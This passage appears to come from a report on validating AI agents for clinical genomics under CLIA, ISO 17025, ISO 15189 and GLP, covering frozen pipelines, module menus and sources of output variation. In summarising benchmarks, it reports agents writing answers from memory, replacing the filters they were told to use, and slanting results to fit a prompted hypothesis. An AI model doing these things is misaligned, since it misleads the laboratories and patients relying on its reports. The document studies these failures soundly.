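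An agent behaves most like an analyst, who also works towards a goal, exercises judgement and learns from earlier cases. Laboratories have long used training, observation and supervision to manage the risk of employing people whose methods nobody can fully specify. But an agent cannot take over the analyst's legal position, because CLIA sets personnel qualifications by education and experience, GLP makes a named individual responsible for each study, and no accreditor can discipline a program. If a laboratory called its agent an analyst to avoid validating it as software, it would lose the stronger set of controls and still have nobody to hold responsible.

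It is sensible to treat the agent as software when controlling it and managing changes, to treat it as part of the method when measuring performance, and to test its judgement with methods borrowed from analyst assessment. None of the regimes requires this combination today, although CLIA's catch-all provision and ISO 17025's flexible approach to validation allow it.

| Regime | What it judges | Who judges | Main evidence | What triggers new work | Legal force |
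|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIA | A clinical laboratory and the performance of its tests | CMS, state inspectors or an approved accreditor | Performance figures for each test, procedures, controls, staff records | A new or modified test; changes of reagents or critical parts; failed controls | US law; a laboratory needs a certificate to report patients' results |
| CAP accreditation | A laboratory, against detailed checklists | CAP's inspectors | CLIA's evidence plus checklist items, including some for sequencing software | New tests and methods, software upgrades, drift in performance | Voluntary, but can serve as the route to a CLIA certificate |
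| ISO/IEC 17025:2017 | Competence for listed testing or calibration work | A national accreditation body | Method validation, measurement uncertainty, software validation | A change that affects a validated method; any change to data systems | Voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it |
| ISO 15189:2022 | Competence of a medical laboratory, from request to advice | A national accreditation body | Similar, plus management of risks to patients | Similar, plus changes that could affect automatic reporting | Voluntary in the US; part of EU law on hospitals' own tests |
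| GLP | The conduct of a nonclinical safety study | The FDA in the US; national monitoring authorities elsewhere | Protocol, procedures, raw data, quality assurance inspections, validated computer systems | A new study; a departure from the protocol; a system change | Law for safety studies that companies submit to regulators |
| FDA device rules | A product and its maker's quality system | The FDA | Evidence of safety and effectiveness or equivalence, design records, software validation | A significant change to the device, unless an authorised change plan covers it; changes to production software | US law for manufacturers; does not reach laboratory-developed test services after the 2025 ruling |

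## Validating a procedure when the agent chooses the steps

A procedure is fixed when the laboratory knows its steps, their order and their parameters (settings such as the minimum number of reads needed to call a variant) before the sample arrives. A fixed procedure can contain branches. For example, System A might run a second variant caller whenever a sample's average depth, the number of reads covering each position, falls below 50. A bioinformatician could still predict from the file exactly what System A would do. Nobody, including its developers, can predict this for System B.

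Roy and colleagues wrote their 2018 guideline for fixed procedures, and its 17 recommendations are far more detailed than CLIA's requirements. This makes it useful for finding exactly where validation fails when an agent chooses the steps.

### The evidence behind the guideline

The guideline's working group searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and found 15,003 articles. They cut these to 147 by narrowing the search, reading the titles and removing duplicates. Two members then read each abstract independently, with a third to settle disagreements, and 24 articles remained. After reading those in full, the group kept 14.

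The 14 studies had little in common. The number of samples used to validate pipelines ranged from 5 to 297, and the minimum depth from 20 to 500 reads. Some studies did not separate results by variant type. The group therefore relied largely on its members' experience and adopted the recommendations by majority vote. It acknowledged that it might not be able to attach a level of published evidence to any recommendation.

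A laboratory can restate a recommendation for agents without overruling a body of experiments. But the members had experience running these tests for patients, and several had seen pipelines miss or misname complicated variants, whereas few people have comparable experience with agents.

The guideline covers turning raw reads into a list of variants of up to 21 bases, with basic annotation. It excludes interpretation, so it would not cover the report that System B drafts, even if the guideline otherwise applied.

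### Applying the recommendations to System B

| The guideline requires | For System B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory validates a pipeline only after it has finished designing and tuning it | The agent does part of the design after the patient's sample arrives | Fails |
| A qualified professional and the laboratory director review and approve every component | They can approve the installed aligners and callers, but not a script that the agent has yet to write | Fails for new scripts |
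| Validation takes place on the software, hardware and network that patients' samples will use | The laboratory can give the agent the same model, tools, permissions and internet access in both settings, though a supplier may control the servers | Can be restated |
| The laboratory validates every filter that removes data before a person sees it | The agent picks thresholds case by case, but the laboratory could validate a permitted range | Fails as written; can be restated as limits |
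| Checks confirm that data files stay complete and unaltered between programs | Ordinary code can run the same checks around the agent | Holds |
| Simulated data may supplement human samples but not replace them | The agent reacts to whatever it finds in a file, so unnaturally clean data could lead it to steps that it would not choose for a patient | Holds, with more force |
| The laboratory reports accuracy separately for each type of variant, using independent data | The laboratory can calculate the same figures, but each one averages over the methods that the agent happened to choose | Holds, but is less informative |

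The file checks matter because some common formats have no marker at the end, so a program can analyse half a file without raising an error. The guideline calls for a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents do. An agent can notice that a file looks odd, but it is less reliable than a checksum. In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) corrupted the input files for ten analysis tasks, and their agent identified the corruption in seven. A checksum would catch almost any accidental change and takes very little computation.

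Independent data also poses a new problem, because the best-known reference samples have published answers that a language model may have learned in training. In *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) examined failed analyses and found that some agents had written whole answers from memory. A laboratory should therefore include samples whose answers it has never published.

### Approved parts and unapproved wholes

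The rule on components weakens System B's case the most. Suppose the director approves three aligners, four variant callers, five depth thresholds and three quality thresholds. The agent can combine them into 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 180 pipelines. The director has approved every component but may have tested only a handful of the complete pipelines.

The order of the parts also matters. Preparing DNA for sequencing attaches artificial DNA to the fragments, and a small program may remove it by cutting the last 30 letters from each read. Roy and colleagues point out that if this program runs at the wrong point, it can cut off 30 letters of the patient's own sequence. The pipeline is then wrong even though the program works exactly as approved.

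An agent that writes new components can create an unlimited number of pipelines. Say System B receives a file from an unfamiliar machine and writes 40 lines of code to remove duplicate reads. Under the guideline, a qualified person would have to review and approve that code before the laboratory used it on a patient. Reading the code might take an hour, and testing it would take longer. The laboratory could not test it on the patient's own sample, because nobody knows the right answer for that sample.

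The guideline offers some support for letting the director approve the agent itself as a single component, because it already allows for commercial pipelines whose algorithms the laboratory cannot see. Under the guideline, laboratories should record the source code only where they have access to it. A laboratory can also send its data to an outside company for analysis, if it gets to know the service and validates its performance for the intended use. An agent's developer could fairly argue that a language model should not have to be more transparent than these pipelines and services.

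A closed commercial program normally applies the same hidden rules to the validation samples and to the next patient's sample, so its success in validation is evidence of how it will perform for that patient, even if nobody knows why it succeeded. An agent differs because it may work out its rules again for each case. This possible variation, rather than secrecy, keeps System B from fitting the guideline, so publishing the model's weights would not help much. The laboratory needs to know how much the agent's choices vary and how often they are bad.

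### How well agents carry out and choose analyses

Agents have improved quickly at short analyses. The first agents tested on BixBench answered only about 17–21% of its 205 bioinformatics questions correctly, according to *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*. In 2026, the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* reported a score of 82.4%. On a cleaned-up subset of 50 questions, GPT-5.5 with added skills and web access got 49 right, and its one error came from an ambiguity over whether a more negative number meant a stronger effect.

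Longer analyses are harder for agents. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies and asked them to reproduce 138 results, such as tables of gene activity. The best of 13 models reproduced 48% closely enough to preserve the original meaning. By October, Gemini 4 Argon had raised the top score to 52%, according to Edison Scientific, which runs the benchmark. Scores on other tests are much higher. On BioMysteryBench, which also consists of complete investigations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 81% in November (Vals AI, *BioMysteryBench*, 2026).

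BixBench3 also provides little evidence of how well agents choose methods, because its instructions name the tools, parameters and filtering rules. Koch and colleagues had to specify these because an agent that picked a different but valid method could otherwise have scored low simply for producing different output. Any laboratory validating System B will have the same difficulty judging the system's intermediate steps, though less difficulty judging its final list of variants.

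Agents do not always use the method they are given, even when the instructions are explicit. OmicsBench has 97 tasks made up of 662 smaller steps, and agents scored between 0.43 and 0.57 out of 1 without feedback. Shaked and Nagisetty found that some agents replaced the statistical filters they were given with their own. The most common failure for every agent was submitting far too many or far too few results. In a gene panel, the report would then include false variants or omit real ones.

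The closest benchmark to the 25-gene panel is *VariantBench*, which has 118 problems on finding and interpreting genetic variants. Bhowmick, Rahmatpour and colleagues ran each problem three times with 26 combinations of a model and the software around it. The two best combinations passed 42.1% of attempts. On the 16 problems about finding small variants, which is the panel's main job, the average pass rate across all combinations was 28.2%.

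A hospital should not treat these figures as System B's likely error rate. The problems test judgement about awkward data, whereas Bhowmick and colleagues found agents proficient at running routine pipelines. The models also predate the GPT-6 generation. Newer ones would probably do better, though the small gain on BixBench3 suggests that progress on this kind of work has not been dramatic.

The repeated runs are more informative for validation. One of the two leading combinations, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, solved 38 problems in all three attempts, failed 59 every time, and solved the other 21 only once or twice. It was therefore unreliable on more than a third of the problems it solved at least once, and a validation study that ran each sample once would have missed this.

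In one case, a patient with bone cancer had received a personal vaccine aimed at mutations in the tumour, so researchers knew which mutations the patient's doctors had considered useful. They gave two leading agents the tumour data and asked them to rank targets. Both agents set strict cutoffs for the share of reads that had to carry a mutation, and both dropped a mutation in the gene *MAP2* because the variant caller had attached a warning tag to it. Their workflows looked plausible, but the agents missed several of the targets the doctors had taken forward.

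### Several analysts, one dataset

Human experts disagree about methods too. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not.

Bertran and colleagues ran the same kind of study with AI agents. They used three datasets, including the one on referees, and told each agent which hypothesis to test and exactly which quantity to estimate. The agents chose everything else, from cleaning the data to the statistical model. Out of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed an AI auditor's check for serious faults. Results still differed among the passing runs, and on a question about television news and political views they differed even in the direction of the effect.

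The experiment also varied the agents' instructions. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, while others were explicitly encouraged to search for supporting results. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The difference was much smaller between agents told only that the hypothesis was plausible and those told only that it was implausible.

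In a second experiment, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) compared agents with 42 human teams that had analysed whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Estimates from teams that favoured immigration and teams that opposed it differed by 0.028 on average. The researchers gave each agent a short paragraph expressing one of these views and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The agents' estimates differed by 0.020, 72% of the human gap. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection to welfare attitudes.

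Across this and three other questions, 86% of 160 agent reports passed an AI review of their methods. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field examined 40 of the reports, and a majority found no major error in 31 (78%). The reviewers saw structured summaries of each analysis, about as detailed as a published paper. Most of the analyses may have been defensible, so the high pass rates don't necessarily mean the reviewers were careless. Each agent had fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. The two camps' results were nearly identical in the first round, diverged as the agents chose what to try next, and diverged further when they chose what to report.

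These are social and health statistics, where nobody knows the true answer, whereas a *BRCA2* variant is either in the patient's DNA or not. Competent pipelines should agree about most variants and disagree mainly about borderline ones, with few reads or in repetitive stretches of DNA. A hospital would not give its agent a political belief, but it might give it a referral letter saying that the patient's mother and sister both had breast cancer. None of these experiments tested whether such a letter would affect the agent's choice of filters.

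A biology study provides some evidence without any such prompting. Fa and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 four times on each of several bioinformatics tasks and compared the final lists, which had an average Jaccard index of 0.43. This index is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both, so two lists of ten genes with six in common would score 6 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.43. That is poor agreement for a laboratory, but the figure does not describe the kind of work that System B does, because the researchers ran the task on human variant calling only once.

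### Letting the agent write the pipeline once

This variation matters because the agent makes its choices again for every patient. The obvious response is to have it choose once, by writing a pipeline that people review and the laboratory then freezes and validates as ordinary software. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) describes this approach, known as Compiled AI, as the limiting case in which all variation ends before the program goes into use.

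For the gene panel, it could work like this:

1. The laboratory writes down the intended use and the required accuracy, and gives the agent 30 samples with known variants.
2. The agent tries different aligners, callers and thresholds on those samples and writes a single pipeline, with every setting stated in the code.
3. A bioinformatician reads the code, inspects the intermediate files and sends back anything that is wrong or unclear.
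4. The director fixes the version, and the laboratory tests it on a separate set of human samples, using the computers that it will use for patients.
5. The laboratory runs the pipeline on patients' samples without any language model.

The second set of samples has to be separate because the agent tuned its thresholds on the first, so results on those 30 would overstate the pipeline's performance. Human developers need to take the same precaution, and the rest of the validation is not new either. Every requirement in the table now applies as written. Five agents might have produced five different pipelines, but the laboratory uses only one and knows which. It could even commission all five, compare them on the development samples and keep the best.

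The frozen pipeline cannot adapt to unusual samples. If its threshold is 20 reads, it will miss a *BRCA2* variant with only 15, which System B might have caught.

The loss is limited because the pipeline can still report that it could not read the position properly. Roy and colleagues recommend calculating depth position by position for this reason, since a summary stating that 95% of letters had at least 50 reads could conceal the one region that matters for the patient. If the laboratory tests 2,000 patients a year and 40 of them send poor samples, freezing the pipeline might lead to 40 repeat tests and some anxious waiting. That seems acceptable if it avoids using an untested threshold. The laboratory could also add a branch for poor samples and validate it with such samples.

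Cases that nobody foresaw are harder, such as a new kind of error caused by a new batch of reagents. A frozen pipeline has no branch for them. An agent might notice the pattern, and Bandara and colleagues report that BaseCamp's monitoring agent could detect samples that passed every individual check but were implausible as a whole. A laboratory could keep this benefit by letting an agent monitor the frozen pipeline and stop a case without being able to change the result, so that a false alarm would only cause a delay.

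### Plausible errors and too much code

A frozen pipeline repeats any mistakes it contains. A reviewer reading the code that dropped the *MAP2* mutation would have seen a filter that removes variants with warning tags, a common and often sensible step. Code review is good at finding misplaced steps but much worse at finding a reasonable rule that is wrong for the particular test. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, human reviewers agreed only weakly about which analyses had major errors, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

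Validation on samples is the better defence, but it catches only the errors that the samples trigger. Roy and colleagues give the example of a position where a patient's reads show two different changes, both of which some pipelines discard as noise. If the validation set had no such position, a pipeline with this fault would pass, and the laboratory would discover the fault only through a patient's case. The group required these variants in the validation set because its members had seen pipelines miss them. Agents may well make mistakes that nobody yet knows to test for.

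The other danger is the amount of material to review, which is greatest when an agent works afresh on each case. In OmicsBench, agents averaged up to 350 tool calls per task. At 30 seconds per call, reviewing 350 calls would take almost three hours per patient, and 40 patients a week would occupy about three full-time reviewers. Fa and colleagues considered full manual review of their agents' work impractical and used a language model as the grader. They told it to prioritize evidence that the agent had completed the pipeline over numerical accuracy. That priority may be reasonable for a benchmark, but it would be wrong in a hospital.

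A frozen pipeline needs this attention only once per version, but an agent can write a new version in an afternoon, and its reviewer reads no faster than before. A laboratory that accepts every improvement will end up with reviewers who skim. It would do better to limit new versions to the number its staff can properly read and test, and to ask the agent for short code built on established tools. An AI reviewer could help find faults, but it should not approve the code. In Miao and colleagues' study, the AI reviewer's verdict matched the human majority's in only 28 of 40 cases.

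### Choosing only among validated modules

A laboratory can also choose a design between the free agent and the frozen pipeline, in which the agent picks the steps for each case from a menu. Suppose the laboratory offers System B two aligners, two callers and three depth thresholds, and forbids new scripts. There are then 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible pipelines. The laboratory can test all of them because it needs to sequence each validation sample only once and can then analyse the same file 12 times.

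If the laboratory distinguishes good, degraded and scanty DNA, the 12 pipelines give it 36 combinations of pipeline and sample to examine, and some will fail. For instance, a threshold of 20 reads might miss too many variants in degraded DNA. Once the laboratory has blocked the failures, it has a list of acceptable pipelines for each kind of sample. An ordinary program could apply most of that list as a fixed pipeline with branches. The agent is worth having only if recognising the kind of sample takes judgement that nobody can write down as a rule.

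An agent can still produce bad results from good pipelines if it chooses between them after seeing their output. Suppose two pipelines each have a 1% chance of missing a patient's harmful variant, and they miss independently. The agent runs both and keeps the shorter list because it looks cleaner. If the lists are otherwise the same, the agent will miss the variant whenever either pipeline does, which has a 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, chance of happening. It has roughly doubled the miss rate using only validated modules. Combining the two lists would reduce the chance of a miss to 0.01%, but the agent would report more false variants. The laboratory therefore has to validate the rule for choosing as well as the modules, or make the agent commit to a pipeline before it sees any variants.

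Software also has to enforce the menu, because instructions are not enough. Agents in OmicsBench replaced filters they had been told to use. Mandl and colleagues describe an experiment in which restricting an agent's steps, forcing its choice of tool and checking its output had mixed effects on whether repeated runs agreed. When the experimenter added a check of the agent's whole plan against a set format before any tool ran, most configurations became fully reproducible. The laboratory can then know what it is testing, although the plan may still be a poor one.

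A menu can leave out choices that matter. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an earlier study in which about a third of 1,120 choices made by AI analysts fell outside the researchers' preset categories. One of the choices outside those categories was enough to change a conclusion. For the gene panel, the modules might not specify how to treat two overlapping reads from the same fragment, which would leave that choice to the agent.

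Mandl and colleagues propose a looser arrangement for software development. The agent may work freely inside a bounded region, but its result must pass a fixed check at the exit to be accepted. This works well for code because a developer can write tests with known answers. For a patient's sample, the exit check can confirm that every position had enough reads and that the control samples gave the right results. But it can't detect that the agent missed a *BRCA2* variant, because the resulting variant list looks just like that of a patient without the variant.

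BaseCamp partly remedies this with a ledger of what each filter removed, which a geneticist could check for a *BRCA2* variant with 15 reads. Bandara and colleagues also report that their agents' settings agreed with expert practice. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than accuracy on samples with known answers, because experts and agents can make the same mistakes.

An agent can be given even less freedom, as in *AVA* (2026), where a standard program finds the variants in tumour samples and a separate agent judges whether each one is real. The main test uses 300 borderline variants, half of them real. Each agent can choose which analyses to run, but it always answers the same question, so a laboratory can count how often it is right. For the 25-gene panel, a frozen pipeline could send variants with 10 to 20 reads to such an agent and those with more reads straight to the geneticist.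 If the agent can comment on a borderline variant but not delete it, a wrong judgement could still mislead the geneticist but could not hide the variant.

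## Varying outputs from identical inputs

Even an agent that only judges borderline variants may give different answers if given the same variant twice. Laboratories have long dealt with varying results, and they distinguish four properties that people often conflate when discussing AI.

### Determinism, repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy

A system is deterministic if the same input and configuration always produce the same output. Repeatability is how closely results agree when a laboratory reruns the same case under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the laboratory changes stated conditions, such as the day, the operator or the machine. Accuracy is how close results are to the right answer.

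| Property | A case that has it | What the same case lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | System A reports a variant only if it has at least 20 reads. The laboratory sequences one patient's blood twice, and the variant gets 21 reads the first time and 19 the second. | The program did exactly what it always does, but the two reports disagree, and one of them is wrong. |
| Repeatability | A machine measures lead in one bag of rice nine times on Monday, and the results agree within 1%. A technician mixes a new calibration solution every morning, and Monday's has the wrong strength. | The last digits differ, Tuesday's results will not match, and Monday's are all wrong. |
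| Reproducibility | Ten laboratories agree within 3% on the lead in the rice, after calibrating with the same faulty reference material. | The results are not identical, and all ten are wrong. |
| Accuracy | Single results scatter by 30%, but the average of many is correct. | No two results agree closely, on the same day or on different days. |

The separation is not quite complete. Good reproducibility implies good repeatability, because ten laboratories cannot agree closely if each one's own results scatter. The method in the last row is accurate only on average, so a customer who pays for one measurement may get an inaccurate result.

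### Measuring variation in numbers

To find out how much a method varies, a laboratory runs the same sample several times a day over several days. It then splits the variation into a part that arises within a run and a part that arises between days. Suppose the food laboratory measures the same rice three times on each of three days, in micrograms of lead per kilogram:

| Day | Results | Mean | Variance |
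|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199, 200, 201 | 200 | 1 |
| 2 | 206, 208, 210 | 208 | 4 |
| 3 | 190, 192, 194 | 192 | 4 |

The laboratory calculates each day's variance, a measure of spread, by squaring each result's distance from the day's mean, adding the squares and dividing by one less than the number of results. The within-run variance is the average of the three days' variances, (1 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 3. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.7, or 0.9% of the overall mean of 200.

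The three daily means have a variance of 64. The within-run scatter left after averaging three results accounts for 3 ÷ 3 = 1 of this, so the between-day variance is 63. A single result on a random day has a variance of 3 + 63 = 66, which gives a standard deviation of 8.1, or 4.1%. If the laboratory had made all nine measurements on one day, it would have reported a standard deviation less than a quarter as large.

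Three days are too few for a real study, and clinical laboratories often use five days with five runs per day. The same calculation works for an agent whose output is a number, such as one that chooses how to subtract the background signal.

### Measuring variation in labels and text

Most of System B's output is not a number. A laboratory cannot average "harmful" and "harmless", so it has to count agreements instead.

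One measure is the share of cases on which all runs agree, but it depends on the number of runs, because an extra run can break agreement but not restore it. The chance that two runs of the same case differ is more stable. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) studies AI models that check whether a manufacturer's documents meet a regulator's expectations. One requirement was that a study of a blood glucose meter should include at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. On five identical requests, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. Five runs make ten pairs, and only the three pairs of "Cannot determine" answers agree, so the chance that two runs differ is 7 in 10.

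Raw agreement can look high simply because one label is common. Suppose System B examines the same 100 variants twice and calls five of them harmful each time, but only one variant is on both lists. The runs agree on that variant and on 91 harmless ones, which is 92% agreement, although they share almost none of the findings that matter. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

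Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two runs that each label 5% of variants harmful at random would agree 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

For text, the laboratory has to decide which differences count. Two reports can name the same variants in different words, and a character-by-character comparison would treat that as a failure. Mandl and colleagues propose calling two outputs equivalent if they match on every property that later steps use, with those properties fixed before the run. For the gene panel, the properties might be the variants, their classification and the evidence for it. Suzuki likewise compared the exact wording separately from the label, the files and the passages that the model relied on. Suzuki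 counted two quotations as the same passage if their positions in the same document overlapped by even one character, which understates how often the evidence changed.

### The same request to 14 commercial services

Suzuki tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes, such as the developer's own interface and another company's cloud platform. This gave 14 deployments (combinations of model and route). Each of the 70 prompts combined a requirement from FDA guidance with public FDA documents on blood glucose meters, and they ranged from 12,000 to about 500,000 characters. Suzuki sent every prompt to each deployment five times a day for two consecutive days, and requested the settings that should minimise variation wherever the provider accepted them.

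All 14 deployments gave differing output for at least one prompt, and the label itself changed in 12 of them. The figures below are for the first day and include a model that Suzuki ran on a private server as a control.

| Model and route | Prompts, out of 70, on which the label changed | Cited passages changed | Any part of the output changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
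| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B, private server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 12 of the 14 deployments, the cited evidence changed more often than the label, up to three times as often. This matters because an expert is supposed to check the AI's answer by reading the passages it cites. In the glucose meter example, the "Satisfied" run cited precision studies that used ten meters, while the "Not satisfied" run cited other studies in the same document that used five meters and two measurements each. An expert who saw only one of these answers would have found that its quotation was real.

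The two rows for Claude Haiku 4.5 describe the same model version with the same settings. If a validation record named only the model, an inspector could not tell which route the laboratory had tested. Suzuki found no comparable difference between routes for the other six models.

Short validation studies can miss variation between days. Within each day, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of every prompt. Between the two days, the label changed on one prompt through one of Google's routes and on two through the other, although the model's name had not changed. A laboratory that validated the model in a single day would have called its labels stable.

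Suzuki measured only consistency, so the table does not rank the models by accuracy. The task also required a single judgement, whereas System B makes dozens in sequence. Suzuki works for GFLOPS, a Tokyo company that sells a system built to avoid this kind of variation. But the commercial tests cost only about $1,300 in total, so any hospital could run something similar on its own cases rather than rely on the company's results.

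### What five runs can exclude

A zero in the table means that Suzuki saw no change. It does not mean that none will occur. If a model departs from its usual answer on a given prompt with probability *p*, the chance of five runs without a departure is (1 − *p*)⁵. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

If a model gives the same answer to a prompt five times, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that the answer changes in no more than 45% of runs. A model that gave an unusual answer one time in ten would still give five identical answers 59% of the time. To exclude a rate above 10% with the same confidence, the laboratory would need 29 identical answers, and to exclude a rate above 1%, 299.

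Testing many prompts gives a better bound on a different quantity, the share of prompts whose label changes across repeated runs. If none of 70 prompts changes its label in five runs, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than 4.2% of similar prompts would do so in five runs. This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but Suzuki's 70 came from only 49 combinations of device and requirement. The result also does not rule out that many prompts each change label once in a hundred runs.

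### Why language models vary

The best-known cause is sampling, in which a model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens, and at a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely one. The standard advice for getting consistent output is to set the temperature to zero, but eight of the 14 deployments rejected the setting, and the four Google deployments accept it but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. Claude Haiku 4.5 did run at zero, but its label still changed on four prompts through one of its two routes.

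Part of the remaining variation comes from arithmetic. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time, so the total is 100. If it splits the list in half, it gets 100 from the first pair and 0.8 from the second, and rounds the total of 100.8 up to 101. Real models keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers at every step. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the output may differ too.

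The order of addition changes because of batching. A provider's server handles requests from many customers together, and its graphics chips (GPUs) divide up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. A hospital's result can therefore depend on how busy the server was at the time, which no hospital can control or record.

Many recent models also write out lengthy reasoning before they answer, and providers often hide some or all of it. When Suzuki set reasoning to the minimum on the eight deployments that allowed this, the number of prompts with changed labels rose in seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna on OpenAI's own interface, it rose from 14 to 42. Longer reasoning gives two runs more chances to diverge, but perhaps it also helps the model reach the same answer by different paths.

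Finally, outputs may vary because the provider has changed the system. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, an opinion article in a pharmaceutical trade magazine, Drapeau (2026) writes that the provider can change the model's weights, hidden instructions, safety filters and servers on its own schedule. Suzuki could observe the commercial services only from outside and does not say which of these causes produced which differences.

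A small difference can also lead an agent to choose a different tool or method, which can have larger effects, as repeated runs of whole analyses have shown. But Mandl and colleagues cite experiments in which repeated runs of an agent took different paths early on and did not necessarily end in different results.

### Batch-invariant inference

Engineers can remove the effect of batching. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab described a way to do this in 2025, and it works roughly as follows:

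1. To produce each token, the model performs a great many long sums. The GPU speeds these up by giving parts of the work to different processing units.
2. Ordinary software chooses the split that keeps the GPU busiest. With many requests in the batch, each unit can handle whole sums. With few, the software breaks a single sum into pieces so that no unit sits idle.
3. The pieces round differently from the whole, as in the three-digit example, so the same request can give slightly different numbers in a large batch and a small one.
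4. Batch-invariant software uses the same split and the same order of addition for a request no matter what else is in the batch. It has to do so in every operation that adds across many numbers, including the multiplication of large tables of numbers and attention, the step in which the model weighs the earlier words.
5. The probabilities then come out identical to the last digit. If the model also always takes the likeliest token, the text is identical too.

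Batch invariance slows processing because it leaves some units idle. Suzuki measured this by sending the 70 prompts to a private server from eight senders at once. With batch invariance on, all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time, but the run took 18% longer. With it off, the output varied for 58 of the 70 prompts, and the label varied for five.

Outputs can still vary in batch-invariant mode. A server reads a long prompt in chunks, and the operator sets how many tokens it may read at once. When Suzuki lowered this limit from 16,600 tokens to 4,096, requests sent one at a time still gave the original output. When eight were sent at once, more than 110 of 776 outputs changed, because the requests now had to share the space in each chunk. Suzuki also tried another model, Qwen3.8-27B, which could not run in batch-invariant mode.

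### A pipeline that repeats exactly

Suzuki's second experiment tested the company's complete pipeline, of which the language model is only one part. The pipeline extracts text from documents, using a separate model to read scanned pages, and cuts the text into chunks. It turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses these lists to find the six chunks that best match a requirement. The Gemma model then writes an assessment, and ordinary code checks that each quotation appears in the source. The pipeline records a checksum after every stage, so comparing two runs shows where they first differ.

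Suzuki ran it on 337 FDA documents about glucose meters, which produced 776 assessments. Suzuki then tried to change the results by interrupting runs, reversing the document order, sending up to 16 requests at once, rerunning it on a later day, and using a second machine with the same model of GPU. The checksums for every document and assessment matched those from the first run. Four runs on documents about infusion pumps also agreed with one another.

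Getting identical outputs required controlling more than the language model. When Suzuki removed batch invariance from only the model that reads scanned pages, the extracted text changed in 13 of 42 scanned documents. Elasticsearch, a popular search program, gave different results for 3 of 33 queries after rebuilding an identical index. A laboratory that made its language model repeatable but not its search tool could still get a different answer, and might look for the cause in the wrong place.

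The result did not carry over to another model of GPU. On an NVIDIA H100, with the same software and settings, 34 of the 776 labels changed, or 4.4%. In 650 assessments, the language model received exactly the same prompt on both chips, yet 30 of those labels changed. The labels changed because the two kinds of chip round differently, not because of random variation on the H100. A second H100 machine exactly reproduced the first one's results eleven days later. Hardware therefore counts as part of the configuration, even if a hospital hasn't changed its software.

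Nobody outside Suzuki's company had reproduced these results when the study appeared. The pipeline is also closer to System A than to System B, because its stages run in a fixed order and the language model makes one judgement at the end. In principle, an agent would also repeat exactly if its model and all its tools did, since each step would receive the same input as before. But System B searches variant databases that grow and reads notes it has written since the last run. The laboratory would have to freeze both for its runs to repeat exactly, and Suzuki did not test an agent of that kind.

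### Whether only deterministic systems can be validated

Suzuki regards exact repetition as a useful condition that buyers can test, and says that regulations do not require it and that it is not enough for validation. There is also a stronger view, on which a system that varies cannot be validated at all. The argument runs like this:

1. A validation justifies relying on a system tomorrow only if the system will behave tomorrow as it did in the test.
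2. A system that can give two outputs for one input may not behave tomorrow as it did in the test.
3. The test results therefore do not justify relying on it.
4. So only deterministic systems can be validated.

Wet-laboratory methods are a counterexample, because their results never repeat exactly, yet laboratories validate them every day. Drapeau mentions tests that measure a drug's strength by its effect on living cells, which vary by nature. The argument goes wrong by using "behave" in two senses. Its first premise is true if behaving the same way means having the same pattern of results, but false if it means giving the same output. The lead method won't return 199, 200 and 201 again, but the laboratory can say that nearly all future results on that rice should fall within about 16 of 200, which is what a customer needs to know.

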